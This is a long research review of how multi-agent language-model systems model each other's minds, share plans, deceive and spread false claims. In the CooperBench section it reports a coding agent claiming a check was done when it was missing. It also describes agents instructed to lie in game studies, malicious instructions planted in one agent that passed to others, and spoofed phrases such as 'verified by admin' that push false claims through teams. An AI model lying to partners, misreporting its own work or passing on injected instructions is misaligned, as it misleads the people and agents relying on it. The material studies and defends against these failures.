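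Agents that planned only for themselves asked more questions. This makes sense because agents ask questions to fill gaps in their own knowledge, and an agent that writes notes about what others know and want may pay less attention to those gaps. The control used only GPT-4o, so it is unknown whether a stronger model would show the same difference.

The judging is fairly reliable for conversations of this kind because the judge checks a list of specific facts rather than forming a general impression. Two of the researchers reviewed its decisions in 30 conversations and agreed with 94.7% of them. For leaks, agreement was lower, at 82.1%, mainly because the judge sometimes counted a mere mention of a secret topic as a leak. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejudged 360 of the conversations and ranked the combinations of model and method in nearly the same order. The large drop in GPT-4o's leak rate is therefore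 believable, but the gap between 1.9% with ToM-Coach and 2.7% with ToM-Belief is too small to mean much.

### Training on guesses that lead to good conversations

ToM-Coach and ToM-Belief rely on prompts, whereas Hwang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Infusing Theory of Mind into Socially Intelligent LLM Agents*, trained small models to write down mental states and then speak based on them. Their ToMAgent holds conversations in which two agents have private goals that may conflict. For example, two friends are camping on a cold night with one blanket, which one wants to share and the other wants to keep.

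Hwang and colleagues produced the training data in five steps:

1. They took the opening of a conversation, at most four turns long, along with the scenario and the agents' goals.
2. The model wrote two hypotheses about the current mental states, covering its own mind and what it thought was in its partner's. Each had to mention at least three of beliefs, desires, intentions, emotions and knowledge.
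3. For each hypothesis, the model wrote two possible replies, which made four candidates.
4. Each reply started a simulated conversation of up to four more turns with a partner running on Qwen2.5-14B.
5. Gemini Flash scored how well each agent had achieved its goal, from 0 to 10. The researchers kept every hypothesis and reply whose average for both agents was at least 9. If there were none, they kept the best.

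They then trained the model to write the selected hypotheses from the context, and the selected replies from the context and hypothesis. After training, the agent writes one description of the mental states and then its message at each turn, and no longer simulates anything.

The researchers also trained versions on the hypotheses or the replies alone. This table shows the average goal scores on 14 difficult scenarios, with both agents using the same version:

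| Version | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no mental states | 4.96 | 5.26 | 4.22 |
| Original model, told to write mental states | 5.27 | 5.86 | 4.80 |
| Trained on replies only, no mental states | 5.23 | 5.70 | 4.85 |
| Trained on mental states only | 5.42 | 6.30 | 5.06 |
| Trained on both (ToMAgent) | 5.88 | 6.32 | 5.68 |

The fairest test of whether the mental states help is to compare ToMAgent with the version trained on replies alone, because both learned from successful conversations. ToMAgent scored 0.6 to 0.8 points higher. On the full set of 90 scenarios, the difference shrank to about 0.2 points for both Qwen models and 0.6 for Llama. Repeated judging runs varied by about 0.13 points, so the Qwen gains on the full set are modest. According to the judge, agents that wrote mental states also generally got on better with their partners.

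ToMAgent has an extra step that the version trained on replies lacks, which gives it time to plan. The step adds one model call and about 4.5 seconds per turn, although ToMAgent writes only about 20% more text in total than the original model. Hwang and colleagues did not test a version that wrote a note of the same length about its own strategy. A control of this kind accounted for most of ToM-Belief's gain with GPT-4o, so some of ToMAgent's gain could also come from planning.

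The scores also depend on language models' ratings of conversations, which are more subjective than checks against a list of facts. Gemini Flash selected the training examples and GPT-5-mini did the main scoring, so ToMAgent wasn't just trained to satisfy the model that scored it. Still, language models may share a bias toward polite compromise. Hwang and colleagues had three other models score the difficult scenarios again. Averaged over all four judges, ToMAgent scored higher than the original model and the version trained on replies for all three base models. With Qwen2.5-7B, the version trained only on mental states scored slightly higher than ToMAgent, and one judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, rated ToMAgent slightly below the untrained model that was told to write mental states.

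People checked only 25 of the judge's assessments and found its reasoning about goals valid in 84% of them. But they judged whether its explanations were acceptable and didn't score the conversations themselves.

### Useful guesses and true ones

ToMAgent's training does not reward a hypothesis for being true. For example, the agent with the blanket might write two hypotheses, "she is cold and would settle for taking turns" and "she is angry that I packed only one blanket." If it suggests taking turns after each one and the simulated partner happily agrees, both hypotheses go into the training data, even if the partner was thinking neither. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge this. They argue that a mental state can have several valid interpretations and define a useful one as a description that helps an agent reason about its partner and reach its goals.

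In one of their sample conversations, Sophia wants to sell the rights to her play, and Miles runs a production company with a small budget. Before Miles has said anything, Sophia's agent writes that he values her input and is eager to discuss a production. The agent has no evidence for this, but the assumption may still be useful because it leads to a friendly opening that Miles is likely to answer in kind.

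A hypothesis that works with one partner may not work with another. Hwang and colleagues paired agents trained by their method with untrained partners of different sizes, and compared them with agents that were only told to write mental states. Training usually raised the two agents' average goal score, as intended, but sometimes lowered the trained agent's own score. For the 3B model, that score fell from 4.35 to 3.95 with a 7B partner and from 3.63 to 3.48 with a 32B partner.

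How much an agent's beliefs about its partner need to be accurate depends on the task. In a negotiation, assuming that the other side is open to compromise can be a good policy even if it isn't. In CoBel-World's transport task, an agent that wrongly believes Bob knows about the apple can leave it on the table. Selecting inferences by their results would favour accurate ones in that task, but only if the simulated conversations were long enough for the mistake to affect the result, and ToMAgent's lasted at most four turns.

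Researchers could directly measure how accurately an agent models its partner. Two ToMAgent agents each write down their own mental state and their guess about the other's, so one agent's guess could be compared with what the other wrote, much as Liang and colleagues compared players' interpretations of hints in Hanabi. In the workplace scenarios, researchers could check ToM-Belief's entries under "knows" and "does not know" against the starting facts and the messages each agent received. The published scores for all these designs instead measure whether the conversation or task went well.

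## Do agents act on the goals and plans they share?

Announcing a goal helps a team only if the agent then acts on it and its partner takes it into account. In a survival game, agents coordinated much better when they could tell each other their plans. But coding agents gained little or nothing from talking, even though many of them agreed on a plan.

### Plans for the next few turns

In the survival game of *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents*, a warrior, a forager and a miner gather resources, craft tools and fight. Some targets require several agents to act in the same turn. Others require one agent to finish within a few turns what another has started. The coordination score is the share of the available reward for such joint achievements that a team earns. On the hardest setting, the researchers took away one ability at a time:

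| What the agents lost | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.5% | 8.8% |
| Private notes | 13.1% | 8.6% |
| Reasoning (reduced for Gemini, switched off for Gemma) | 9.7% | 5.5% |
| Messages | 5.3% | 3.8% |

Removing messages hurt both models the most. Part of the effect of reasoning may also come from messages, because Gemini's messages shrank from an average of 132 characters to 53 when it reasoned less.

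Gemini often used its messages to propose a joint target, assign an action to a teammate or coordinate timing. One early message did all three by naming a tree that needed three agents, giving each agent a side to stand on, and proposing that they act together once everyone was ready. Fewer than 2% of either model's messages contained a question. In about a fifth of their reasoning traces, agents noted something a teammate had agreed to do, so they took at least some announcements into account. Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, labelled the traces for this figure, and nobody checked its labels against human judgement.

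Being able to talk did not ensure that agents coordinated well. GPT-5.4 made nearly as much general progress as Gemini but scored only 4.2% on coordination. Six teams that mixed different models scored an average of 3.3 points lower on coordination than the same models did when working with copies of themselves.

### Plans for a shared program

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu et al., 2026) tests pairs of coding agents on 652 tasks in existing open-source projects. Each agent has to add one feature. The two features are compatible, but in 77% of the tasks the researchers' own solutions conflict when merged. Each agent works on a separate copy of the program and can't see its partner's changes. It can send messages at any time, and software adds them to the partner's next prompt. A program then merges the two copies, and the pair succeeds only if the result passes the tests for both features.

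| Model | One agent adds both features | Two agents, no messages | Two agents, with messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48% | 28% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 27% | 26% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36% | 15% | 14% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 22% | 15% | 13% |
| Qwen3-30B | 6% | 3% | 5% |

Agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on messages. Under a standard merge alone, which fails if both agents changed the same lines, GPT-5 pairs succeeded in 20% of tasks with messages and 14% without. This advantage disappeared once the merging software also tried to repair conflicts, so the messages had mostly prevented problems that simple software could fix.

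Pairs that shared a plan in their first turn ran into merge conflicts 29% of the time, compared with 51% for other pairs. But agents can agree on who edits which lines without agreeing on what the code should do. In one failed run, two agents divided up the lines correctly but never discussed which parameter values their code should use. The prompt may have encouraged this, because it contained instructions to give exact line numbers and repeated warnings about merge conflicts, but much less about making the two features work together.

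To find out why pairs failed, Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed runs and assigned each a cause:

| Cause | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| An agent ignored its partner's announced plan | 42% | Both agents announced their edits, and one then wrote its code as if the other's would not exist |
| An agent did not do what it had promised | 32% | An agent promised to add a check and later reported it done, but the merged program did not contain it |
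| The agents failed to exchange information | 26% | One agent asked "Which approach would you prefer?" and got no answer |

In about three quarters of these runs, an agent had stated its plan before the failure. These causes are more specific than "inter-agent misalignment" in the MAST taxonomy, but the percentages are rough because they come from only 50 runs. The largest category looks like another gap between literal and functional theory of mind. But nobody asked the agents what they thought their partners were doing, so some may have lost track of the plan rather than failed to act on it.

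Khatua and colleagues suggest another explanation, which they did not test. Developers train models to be wary of claims they can't verify, and an agent working on a separate copy of the code can't verify that its partner "added the handler at line 50". It may then keep working as if the handler did not exist.

### Messages that agents read too late

*Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) later repeated the comparison with newer agents that worked for different people. Two programmers each gave an agent a request, and neither agent saw the other's request. In some tasks, the requests called for conflicting changes to the same code, though a single careful solution could satisfy both. In others, the agents' code had to work together, which would fail if, for example, one agent's function returned a list and the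 other agent's code expected a dictionary.

The table shows how often the combined program satisfied both requests. The figures for open models are averages over six set-ups (three models, each run in two coding harnesses) and cover more tasks than the figures for Claude.

| | Claude Opus 4.8, clashing | Claude Opus 4.8, fitting | Open models, clashing | Open models, fitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
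| One agent has both requests | 62% | 86% | 60% | 72% |
| Two agents, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% | 19% | 53% |
| Two agents, aware but silent | 26% | 60% | 19% | 58% |
| Two agents exchange messages freely | 20% | 63% | 24% | 66% |
| Two agents use messages as checkpoints | 22% | 71% | 27% | 64% |
| Two agents exchange messages and see each other's request | 56% | 83% | 48% | 71% |

Messages brought small but fairly consistent gains for the open models. For Claude, the differences between silent pairs and pairs that used messages are too small to draw conclusions from, given only 50 clashing and 35 fitting tasks.

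Mediratta and colleagues found that about a third of Claude's messages were never read, and that recipients read only 21–23% before making their first edit. These agents had to fetch their messages, whereas CooperBench put them in the partner's prompt automatically. They fetched them mainly when starting and finishing work. By the time an agent read a message, it had often already built its part on a different assumption.

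The conversations were mostly sensible. In the clashing tasks, 88% were about the code that mattered and 59% reached a concrete agreement. In the fitting tasks, the figures were 76% and 74%. Some pairs agreed on a correct design but still failed because each agent left the merging to the other, both avoided the contested code, or one created a new conflict by changing variable names or quotation marks. Agents often tried to keep their commitments and failed, so a broken promise between coding agents is poor evidence that the sender was insincere.

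The last row of the table is the best evidence in these coding studies that knowing a partner's goal helps. When both agents had each other's request from the start, 85% of their conversations about clashing tasks named one agent as the owner of the contested code. The share of runs with conflicts fell from 67% to 18%. Runs with a named owner succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 29% for the others. But the prompt also told these agents to solve both problems together, and in 15% of conversations one agent did all the work while the other withdrew, so some of the gain came from one agent working alone.

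Seeing what a partner did without knowing why could even make an agent more likely to overwrite the partner's work. In another version, the agents took turns on the same copy. When the second agent could also read the history of the first agent's edits, the share of handovers in which it overwrote much of that work rose from 15% to 30%. Agents often compared the earlier edits with their own request, took them for failed attempts at it, and replaced them.

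### Why talking helped more in the game

In the survival game, messages reach teammates automatically and most plans cover only a few turns. The agents can also see whether a teammate has reached the tree, and wait if it hasn't. A coding agent has to keep to an agreement over dozens of steps without seeing its partner's work, and nobody notices a missing check until the end.

The scoring also favours the survival game over the coding task. A survival team earns credit for every joint achievement, so a few well-timed plans raise its score, while a coding pair gets nothing if a single detail doesn't match. Three agents also find it very hard to strike the same target in the same turn without messages, whereas two separately written features sometimes merge without trouble.

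These explanations rest on comparisons between studies that used different models and tasks, and no experiment has varied the conditions one at a time. The results also differ less than they appear to, since even the best team of language models in the game earned less than a quarter of the coordination reward at every difficulty level.

### Promises that software can check

The pairs in CooperBench that coordinated well tended to make specific commitments that a partner could rely on without seeing the work. They gave exact line ranges, for instance, or offered a choice between two fully described plans, and both agents confirmed the result. *AECP* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes such commitments compulsory and has the harness enforce them. Its agents coordinate through two kinds of structured record and can't send each other free-form messages.

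The first kind is a contract, which is a goal message in a form that software can check:

1. An agent declares what its part of the program will provide, such as a function's name, its inputs and what it returns.
2. The harness creates an empty placeholder with that name, so partners can start writing code that uses the function.
3. When the agent submits its code, the harness compares it with the declaration and rejects it if they clearly don't match.
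4. If the agent changes the declaration, the harness alerts every partner that depends on it. Those partners can't finish until they have read the new version.

The second kind is a finding about the code, such as "this function returns nothing if the user does not exist". The harness stores the finding and shows it to other agents when they open the code it concerns. This addresses late reading, because an agent doesn't have to remember an old message or decide to check for new ones.

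Xue and colleagues tested five models on three sets of tasks in which agents build a program from a written description. On average, the programs passed 52% of hidden tests when three agents used these records, 47% when one agent worked alone, and about 41% when three agents used free-form messages. In relative terms, the records raised the pass rate by 28.2% over messages and by 10.6% over a single agent. The agents using messages had the same division of work as those using records and, unlike the pairs in CooperBench, shared one workspace, so access to each other's files is not enough to make free-form messages work.

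In runs with Claude Opus 4.6, the harness caught at least one broken contract in 54% of tasks. Without the check, partners might have built on these faulty parts. But the check covers only the form of the code, so a function with the right name and inputs passes even if it calculates the wrong thing.

The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of checking promises, because the agents with records also received findings at the right moment. A team isn't always worth the extra tokens. The team with records used 46% more tokens than a single agent. In one run with Opus 4.6, the single agent did best on easy tasks and slightly better than the team on medium ones, while the team did better on hard tasks.

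Xue and colleagues also planted malicious instructions in one agent. The instructions reached other agents in 19 of 20 cases when agents used free-form messages, and in none when they used records. With records, the agent had tried to pass the instructions on in a message, which the system doesn't allow. Nobody tested what happens if an agent writes such instructions into a contract or a finding.

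### When a stated goal is credible

Two agents building the same program have no reason to mislead each other. When agents' interests differ, the receiver of a plan has to consider whether the sender would still want to carry it out once the receiver believed it.

In the two-option game from Mu and colleagues, an agent that says "I will stay with A" has reason to do so, because staying with A earns it the most if its partner believes the message and picks B. An agent that says "I will cooperate" in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma has reason to break its promise. With typical payoffs, each agent earns 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it earns 5 and the other earns nothing. So if the partner believes the promise and cooperates, the sender earns 3 points by keeping it and 5 by breaking it. An agent that plans to defect also benefits if its partner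 expects cooperation, so it would send the same message as an honest agent.

Repetition can make the promise credible. Suppose that a partner never cooperates again after a broken promise, and that another round follows with probability *δ*. Breaking the promise gains 5 − 3 points now and loses 3 − 1 points in every later round. Keeping it pays if

$$\frac{\delta}{1-\delta}\,(3-1) \;\ge\; 5-3, \qquad \text{that is, if } \delta \ge \tfrac{1}{2}$$

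The fraction on the left is the expected number of further rounds. The calculation assumes the partner can recognise a broken promise, which is harder when agents sometimes defect by accident.

In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, two agents running on Gemma 3 12B played 30 rounds without knowing when the game would end, and software reversed 10% of their choices to simulate accidents. Each agent had a secret instruction. Benevolent agents were told not to deceive or exploit others, neutral agents only to maximise their own payoff, and deceptive agents to mislead their opponents for their own benefit.

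| Instruction | Promises to cooperate that the agent broke | What a message revealed about the sender's next action |
|---|---|---|
| Benevolent | 0% | 0.50 bits |
| Neutral | 1.1% | 0.49 bits |
| Deceptive | 84% | 0.02 bits |

One bit is enough to predict a choice between two equally likely actions. The neutral agents were honest even though nobody told them to be. Their honesty also benefited them, since messages let a partner tell an accident from an attack. After both agents had defected, a neutral agent's chance of returning to cooperation rose from 9% without messages to 22% with them.

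Deceptive agents promised cooperation in 89% of the rounds in which they defected and 75% of those in which they cooperated, so a partner could hardly use their promises to predict what they would do. Reading their private reasoning wouldn't have helped much either, since a simple program that searched it for telltale words could not distinguish planned lies from promises broken by accident. A program that used the model's internal activations distinguished them perfectly, but the test included only 25 accidental cases.

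An agent that recognises a liar in the prisoner's dilemma can respond by no longer cooperating with it. In the study's second game, four agents harvest apples from a shared orchard, and some of them must give up their harvest to keep it clean. Responding to a liar is much harder here because everyone benefits from the cleaning, including agents who never help. When one deceptive agent joined three benevolent ones, messages raised its payoff from 3.76 to 7.13 per round and lowered theirs from 2.14 to 1.38. All these results come from one small model, and the deceptive agents were following instructions, so the results don't show how often agents would lie without being told to.

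### Understanding a partner without cooperating

Agents can also understand each other's intentions correctly and still not work together. In *CollabSim*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) adapt four experiments on human teams for language-model agents. After every action, they question each agent about the state of the task, its teammates' intentions and its own reasoning, and use the answers to measure how far the agents share an understanding of the task.

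The DayTrader experiment has the same conflict of interest as the orchard. In each round, agents put money into private investments or into a group investment that earns more in total but pays everyone an equal share. If all of them correctly expect the others to invest privately, each has a good reason to do the same. The agents could therefore score high on shared understanding even if none of them cooperates.

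Another of the experiments, Shape Factory, shows that a score for shared understanding can be a poor guide to teamwork. Each agent makes one shape cheaply but has orders for other shapes, so the agents have to trade. In the standard version, Llama 4 agents scored 0.88 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet agents scored 0.79, yet none of the Llama agents completed their orders, while a third of the Claude agents did. Chen and colleagues also told agents to maintain a shared understanding and keep track of their teammates. This raised the Claude agents' score to 0.81, but the share that completed their orders did not change.

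### Did the lie work?

Task results can be just as misleading about deception. Mirakhor (2026), in *Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems*, a master's thesis at Carnegie Mellon University, had language models play more than 8,700 games based on Among Us. In the game, one or more impostors secretly kill crew members, and the players meet to discuss who the impostors are and vote someone out. An impostor can win without fooling anyone, so a win doesn't show that it talked its way out of suspicion.

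To tell these apart, Mirakhor asked the players for their beliefs at fixed points during each meeting. The probabilities they gave were well calibrated. The thesis then compares these beliefs with ratings based on wins:

| Rating based on wins | What the beliefs or the game measured | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| As a crew member | Skill at detecting impostors | 0.81 |
| As an impostor | Survival | 0.47 |
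| As an impostor | Skill at deceiving the crew | 0.22 |

Winning as a crew member is a good sign that a model can detect impostors, but winning as an impostor is only weak evidence that it can deceive. The correlation between impostor wins and deception skill was 0.22, which could easily be chance with about 20 models. Larger open models were better than smaller ones at detecting impostors but no better at deceiving. To find out whether an agent deceived others about its plans, researchers need to ask those agents what they believed before and after hearing its false statement.

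## How does a wrong belief spread from one agent to the team, and what stops it?

An agent can mislead its team through an honest mistake. In the bomb-defusal game of Li and colleagues, agents sometimes chose a move that the rules did not allow and announced it to their teammates in the same turn. In one case, Alpha wrote that it was moving to Room 8, which it could not reach. The game rejected the move, but the message still went out. The error can then spread in four steps:

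1. Alpha has a false belief about the map, because it thinks it can get to Room 8.
2. Alpha announces the move as if it were certain. Nothing in the message tells Charlie that the route might not exist.
3. Charlie may conclude that Alpha has seen Room 8 and knows what is in it. This would be a false first-order inference. Charlie could avoid it, because its own prompt lists where its teammates are.
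4. Alpha has to work out what Charlie concluded. If it doesn't realise that Charlie may now credit it with knowledge it lacks, it makes a second-order error and has no reason to send a correction.

The researchers tested only the last step. They asked Alpha, "Is Charlie aware that you know the contents of Room 8?" The question is tricky because Alpha does not know the contents. The human annotators pointed this out and added that Charlie might assume otherwise because of the message, but should be able to tell from Alpha's location that Alpha never arrived. Their answer mistakenly switches from Room 8 to Room 5 halfway through.

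A GPT-4 agent with a written belief state replied that Charlie was "not explicitly aware" of this but might assume that Alpha would eventually learn what was in the room. The agent recognised that the message could affect Charlie's beliefs but missed that it had never reached Room 8 itself. Nobody asked Charlie what it believed, so the case doesn't confirm that the false belief spread. If the belief did spread, Charlie might leave Room 8 to Alpha, and neither would inspect the bombs there.

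### How an inference becomes a premise

Suppose a third agent, C, joins the search for the key in the four-room house. A has seen B leave room 3 after a moment and infers that B thinks the room is empty.

- A writes to C, "B found nothing in room 3." It leaves out that it only saw B walk out.
- C treats this as something B observed and tells everyone, "Room 3 is empty." A claim about B's mind has become a claim about the room.
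- A reads C's message and becomes more confident, although C knows only what A told it.

B had only gone to fetch a lamp, but when it reads C's message, it may assume that someone else has searched room 3, and so not go back.

In *LaunderBench*, Jiao, Liao and Sun (2026) tested how easily language models lose track of where a claim came from. They invented facts, such as the founding year of a fictional place called Veramoor, and gave models five pages for each, all tracing back to one weak source, such as an anonymous forum post whose author admitted to guessing. When asked directly, GPT-4o recognised the weak sourcing in 97 of 100 cases. But its written summaries did not preserve that judgement, and when it had to answer from a summary alone, it presented the claim as established in 76 of 100 cases.

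Another test shows that models can treat repetition of a single source as independent confirmation. Jiao and colleagues wrote all the pages in the same neutral style and changed only two citations, so that the pages traced back to either one shared origin or two independent ones. GPT-5.5 called the claim established in 4 of 100 cases with a shared origin and 93 of 100 with independent origins. OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4.8 also distinguished clearly between the two conditions. The other nine models distinguished between them little or not at all, including GPT-4o, which accepted the claim every time.

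The repeated sources here were web pages, not messages from teammates. An agent reads both as text in its prompt, so it could easily make the same mistake with messages. DeepSeek's model made that mistake with the repeated facts in Imel and colleagues' tests.

### Measuring how far a false claim spreads

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, follow a single false claim through a team of agents. They count an agent as having adopted the claim if its output states the claim or depends on it, but not if it mentions the claim only to reject it. For example, an agent that writes a program to load data from an outdated address has adopted the claim that the address is correct, even if it never mentions the address.

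The adoption probability *sᵢ(t)* is the chance that agent *i* has adopted the claim by round *t*, estimated from repeated runs. Coverage, *S(t)*, is the average of these probabilities across the team. The team has reached false consensus when coverage stays above a chosen threshold for a set number of rounds.

Xie and colleagues model the change from one round to the next as

$$s_i(t+1) = (1-\delta)\,s_i(t) + \big(1-s_i(t)\big)\Big[1-\prod_{j}\big(1-\beta\, s_j(t)\big)\Big]$$

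The product runs over the agents *j* whose messages agent *i* reads. *β* is the chance that one message from an agent with the false claim passes the claim on, and *δ* is the rate at which agents drop the claim. If *β* is 0.37, an agent that hears the claim from one teammate has a 37% chance of adopting it. If it hears the claim from three, the chance is 1 − 0.63³, or 75%. The formula gives 75% even if all three copied the claim from the same place, because it counts each message as a separate chance of persuasion.

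The researchers fitted the formula to teams with different structures:

| Team structure | *β* | *δ* | Final coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| One central agent linked to the rest | 0.67 | 0 | 100% |
| Chain | 0.92 | 0.005 | 92% |
| Chain with links between agents at the same stage | 0.85 | 0.02 | 82% |
| Agents that broadcast to each other | 0.37 | 0.025 | 98% |

The values of *δ* are close to zero, so agents almost never dropped the claim after adopting it. This explains how the claim could reach 98% of a team even when each message had only a 37% chance of passing it on.

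When few agents have adopted the claim, the model predicts growth if *βρ(A)* > *δ*. Here *A* is a matrix that records who reads whom, and *ρ(A)* is its spectral radius, the size of its largest eigenvalue. In a team of four agents that all read each other, *ρ(A)* is 3, so the condition holds easily with the fitted values. In a strict one-way chain, *ρ(A)* is 0, so the condition predicts no growth, even though a false claim can still pass from each agent to the next until it reaches the last. Xie and colleagues describe the condition as a heuristic, not a calibrated predictor of risk.

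They also planted a plausible but outdated notice about a data source in six popular frameworks for building agent teams. In five of them, every agent came to rely on the notice, even though some of the teams included a reviewer. How far an error spread depended heavily on where it started. In LangGraph, a false claim from the supervising agent reached the whole team, while one from a worker reached only 9.7%. In CrewAI, the figures were 100% and 15.9%.

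The notice was part of the first agent's system instructions, which models usually treat as authoritative. When the researchers inserted a false claim as a plain message instead, it seldom affected the final result, except on mathematics problems in one framework, where it corrupted 46.7% of results. Adding phrases such as "per company policy" or "verified by admin" raised the share of corrupted results to between 85% and 100% in every framework except CrewAI. A claim therefore spreads much more easily if it appears well founded, and an agent that reports its own inference as fact accidentally makes it appear that way.

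Xie and colleagues also report that errors become harder to correct over time. On average, a correction at step 2 came after 1.0 rounds of polluted messages, and one at step 6 came after 3.9. But this measure counts messages written before the correction, so any delay would raise it. It shows how much a late correction has to undo, but doesn't show that agents resist it.

### When later agents correct the error

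Passing an answer along a chain can also remove errors. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) ran 500 chains of two or three agents on ten topics, such as photosynthesis and the Roman Empire. Each agent read the question and all earlier answers, then wrote an improved answer. The researchers scored how far the claims in each answer departed from a set of reference facts, from 0 (best) to 1 (worst). In three-agent chains, the average score fell from 0.422 to 0.272.

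From one answer to the next, agents corrected or weakened 54.6% of the tracked claims and amplified only 7.3%. But they deleted or wrongly "corrected" another 15.2%, and a separate measure of factual accuracy fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769. The error score may have fallen partly because agents said less, especially since a true claim scores badly if nothing in the reference set resembles it.

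The order of the models is a bigger problem. The published averages imply that GPT-5.3 always wrote first, DeepSeek-V3 second and Llama-3-70B third. The improvement could come from later models correcting earlier answers, or those models might have scored better anyway. A single agent that could look up documents reached an accuracy of 0.798, higher than the three-agent chain, so access to a source may have been more useful than two more agents.

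In a related study, *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs*, Jamshidi (2026) had six agents answer general-knowledge questions over five rounds. Errors increased by a factor of 1.34, and by a factor of 1.45 in networks where a few agents had most of the connections.

The results may differ partly because agents can check some claims against general knowledge but not others. A model can use its training to spot a mistake in an earlier answer about photosynthesis, but not to check whether a project has moved its data. This can't fully explain the difference, because Jamshidi's questions were also about general knowledge. However, some of those questions came from a test built around common misconceptions, which several models may share, and the agents read each other's answers repeatedly instead of passing them along once. An inference about what Charlie believes is more like the notice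 about the data source, since general knowledge can't confirm it.

### False claims about a partner's mind

Nearly all these measurements concern false claims about the task or the world. Claims about a partner's mind could spread differently. A partner can change its belief as soon as it reads the next message, so a report of that belief may be out of date by the time another agent reads it. The partner can also correct a false claim about its beliefs directly, if it sees the claim.

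A false claim about what others intend can become true because agents believe it. Liu, Dalton and colleagues (2026), in *Be Careful Who You Trust*, used a stag hunt, a game in which agents choose between hunting a stag together and catching a hare alone. In the version they studied most closely, five agents announce their choices in turn. If at least three choose the stag, each stag hunter earns 4 points; otherwise, stag hunters earn nothing. Catching a hare always earns 2. An agent that treats the others' choices as independent should hunt the stag if it thinks each of them is at least 39% likely to do so. A false report that the others prefer hares could push its estimate below 39%, and if enough agents then choose hares, the report becomes true.

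Liu and colleagues tested seven models, including GPT-5.2 and Llama 3.1 8B, in teams of identical agents. After some agents had chosen, software reversed their choices in the public record and wrote matching justifications. When it did this to four of the five agents, 12% of hunts succeeded, compared with 97% when it did this to one.

Most of this failure happened because the software also carried out the reversed choices, not because trust collapsed. Four agents that chose the stag were made to catch hares, so the hunt had to fail. Under the agents' original choices, 78% of the hunts would have succeeded. The unaffected agents did tend to follow the reports they read. Those that saw only stag reports were about 50 percentage points more likely to choose the stag than those that saw no stag reports. This is a correlation, and the researchers had no matching games without reversals.

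The design has a more serious limit as a test of false beliefs about partners. A report that an agent would catch a hare was false about the model's original choice but true about what the agent would do, so teammates who believed it predicted correctly. A proper test would falsify the report without changing the action, and Liu and colleagues identify this as future work.

Few experiments appear to plant a false belief or goal about a partner and then follow it through a team. Mu and colleagues come close, but they build the wrong assumptions about a partner's depth of reasoning into their agents, and the agents don't pass them to each other in messages. In the bed and office example, Bob got his false belief about what Alice thought from a message, but Wang and colleagues do not report how often such errors happened or whether they spread.

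### Keeping the grounds attached to a claim

If claims spread because agents leave out the basis for them, a simple remedy is to include it. Jiao and colleagues had models label each claim as well or weakly sourced and attach the label to the summary. The next call received only the summary and the label, not the original pages.

| Model | Weakly sourced claims it labelled correctly | Called established, summary only | Called established, with its own label | Called established, with Claude Opus's label |
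|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 23 of 100 | 96 | 73 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 55 of 100 | 76 | 44 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 97 of 100 | 76 | 3 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 92 of 100 | 78 | 8 | 0 |

This is strong evidence that a label can stop a weak claim from being treated as fact. With Opus's labels, the models also accepted all the well-sourced claims, so they had not become cautious about everything. A fixed English sentence worked as well as a data field. When the researchers instead asked for the sourcing to be explained in free prose, the models still rejected every weak claim but accepted only 344 of 384 well-sourced ones.

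Models accept labels even when the labels are wrong, which is a weakness of labelling. When a deliberately poor labeller marked weak claims as independent, the models called 159 of the 164 claims established. An agent that mistakes an inference for an observation would attach the wrong label and make the error more convincing. Each test also covered only one claim and one handover.

Cao and Dou (2026), in *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, tested longer chains in which five small open models, or five copies of one, each summarised a claim for the next. The claims came from a fact-checking collection, and the evidence there neither supported nor contradicted them. In half of the runs, each agent also received a record of the claim's support status, source, evidence and history.

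| After five agents | Text only | With the record |
|---|---|---|
| Same meaning as the original, copies of one model | 62.7% | 97.0% |
| Same meaning as the original, different models | 31.3% | 95.7% |
| Unsupported additions as a share of the text, copies of one model | 31% | 2% |
| Unsupported additions as a share of the text, different models | 59% | 3% |

Without the record, the chain of different models ended up contradicting the original claim about a fifth of the time. The record clearly helped agents pass a claim on unchanged, but the prompt also asked for the claim in a separate field, which may have encouraged copying, and the researchers did not test the parts of the record separately. Passing on an unsupported claim unchanged does not add evidence for it. Cao and Dou measured whether agents preserved the warning, not whether anyone relied on the claim less because of it.

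### Checking claims on the way

Xie and colleagues went further and built software that can stop a message. It works in four steps:

1. It splits each message into single claims and compares them with claims it has already confirmed.
2. It lets confirmed claims through and marks contradicted ones for correction.
3. It either forwards uncertain claims with a warning or checks them against outside evidence.
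4. If a message contains contradicted claims, it returns the message to the sender with the conflicting evidence and asks for a new version.

The researchers tested this in three frameworks with false claims inserted in several ways. The table shows how often teams finished with a usable result that did not contain the false claim:

| Protection | Usable and free of the false claim | Tokens per such result |
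|---|---|---|
| Agents review their own messages before sending them | 32% | 12,749 |
| Stop contradicted claims, forward uncertain ones with a warning | 88% | 21,227 |
| Also check uncertain claims from central agents | 91% | 30,844 |
| Check all uncertain claims | 93% | 57,610 |

Self-review failed almost completely when the false claim sounded official. An existing filter that judges whole messages kept the false claim out of 79% of final results, but only 11% of runs ended with a usable result. Checking each claim separately therefore matters, because the software can remove one sentence and keep the rest of the work.

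When Xie and colleagues kept error detection but removed the step that blocks or returns claims, only 3% of results were free of the false claim, about the same as with no protection. Labels did work in *LaunderBench*, but there the prompt told the receiving model what each label allowed it to say, so a warning may need an instruction to go with it.

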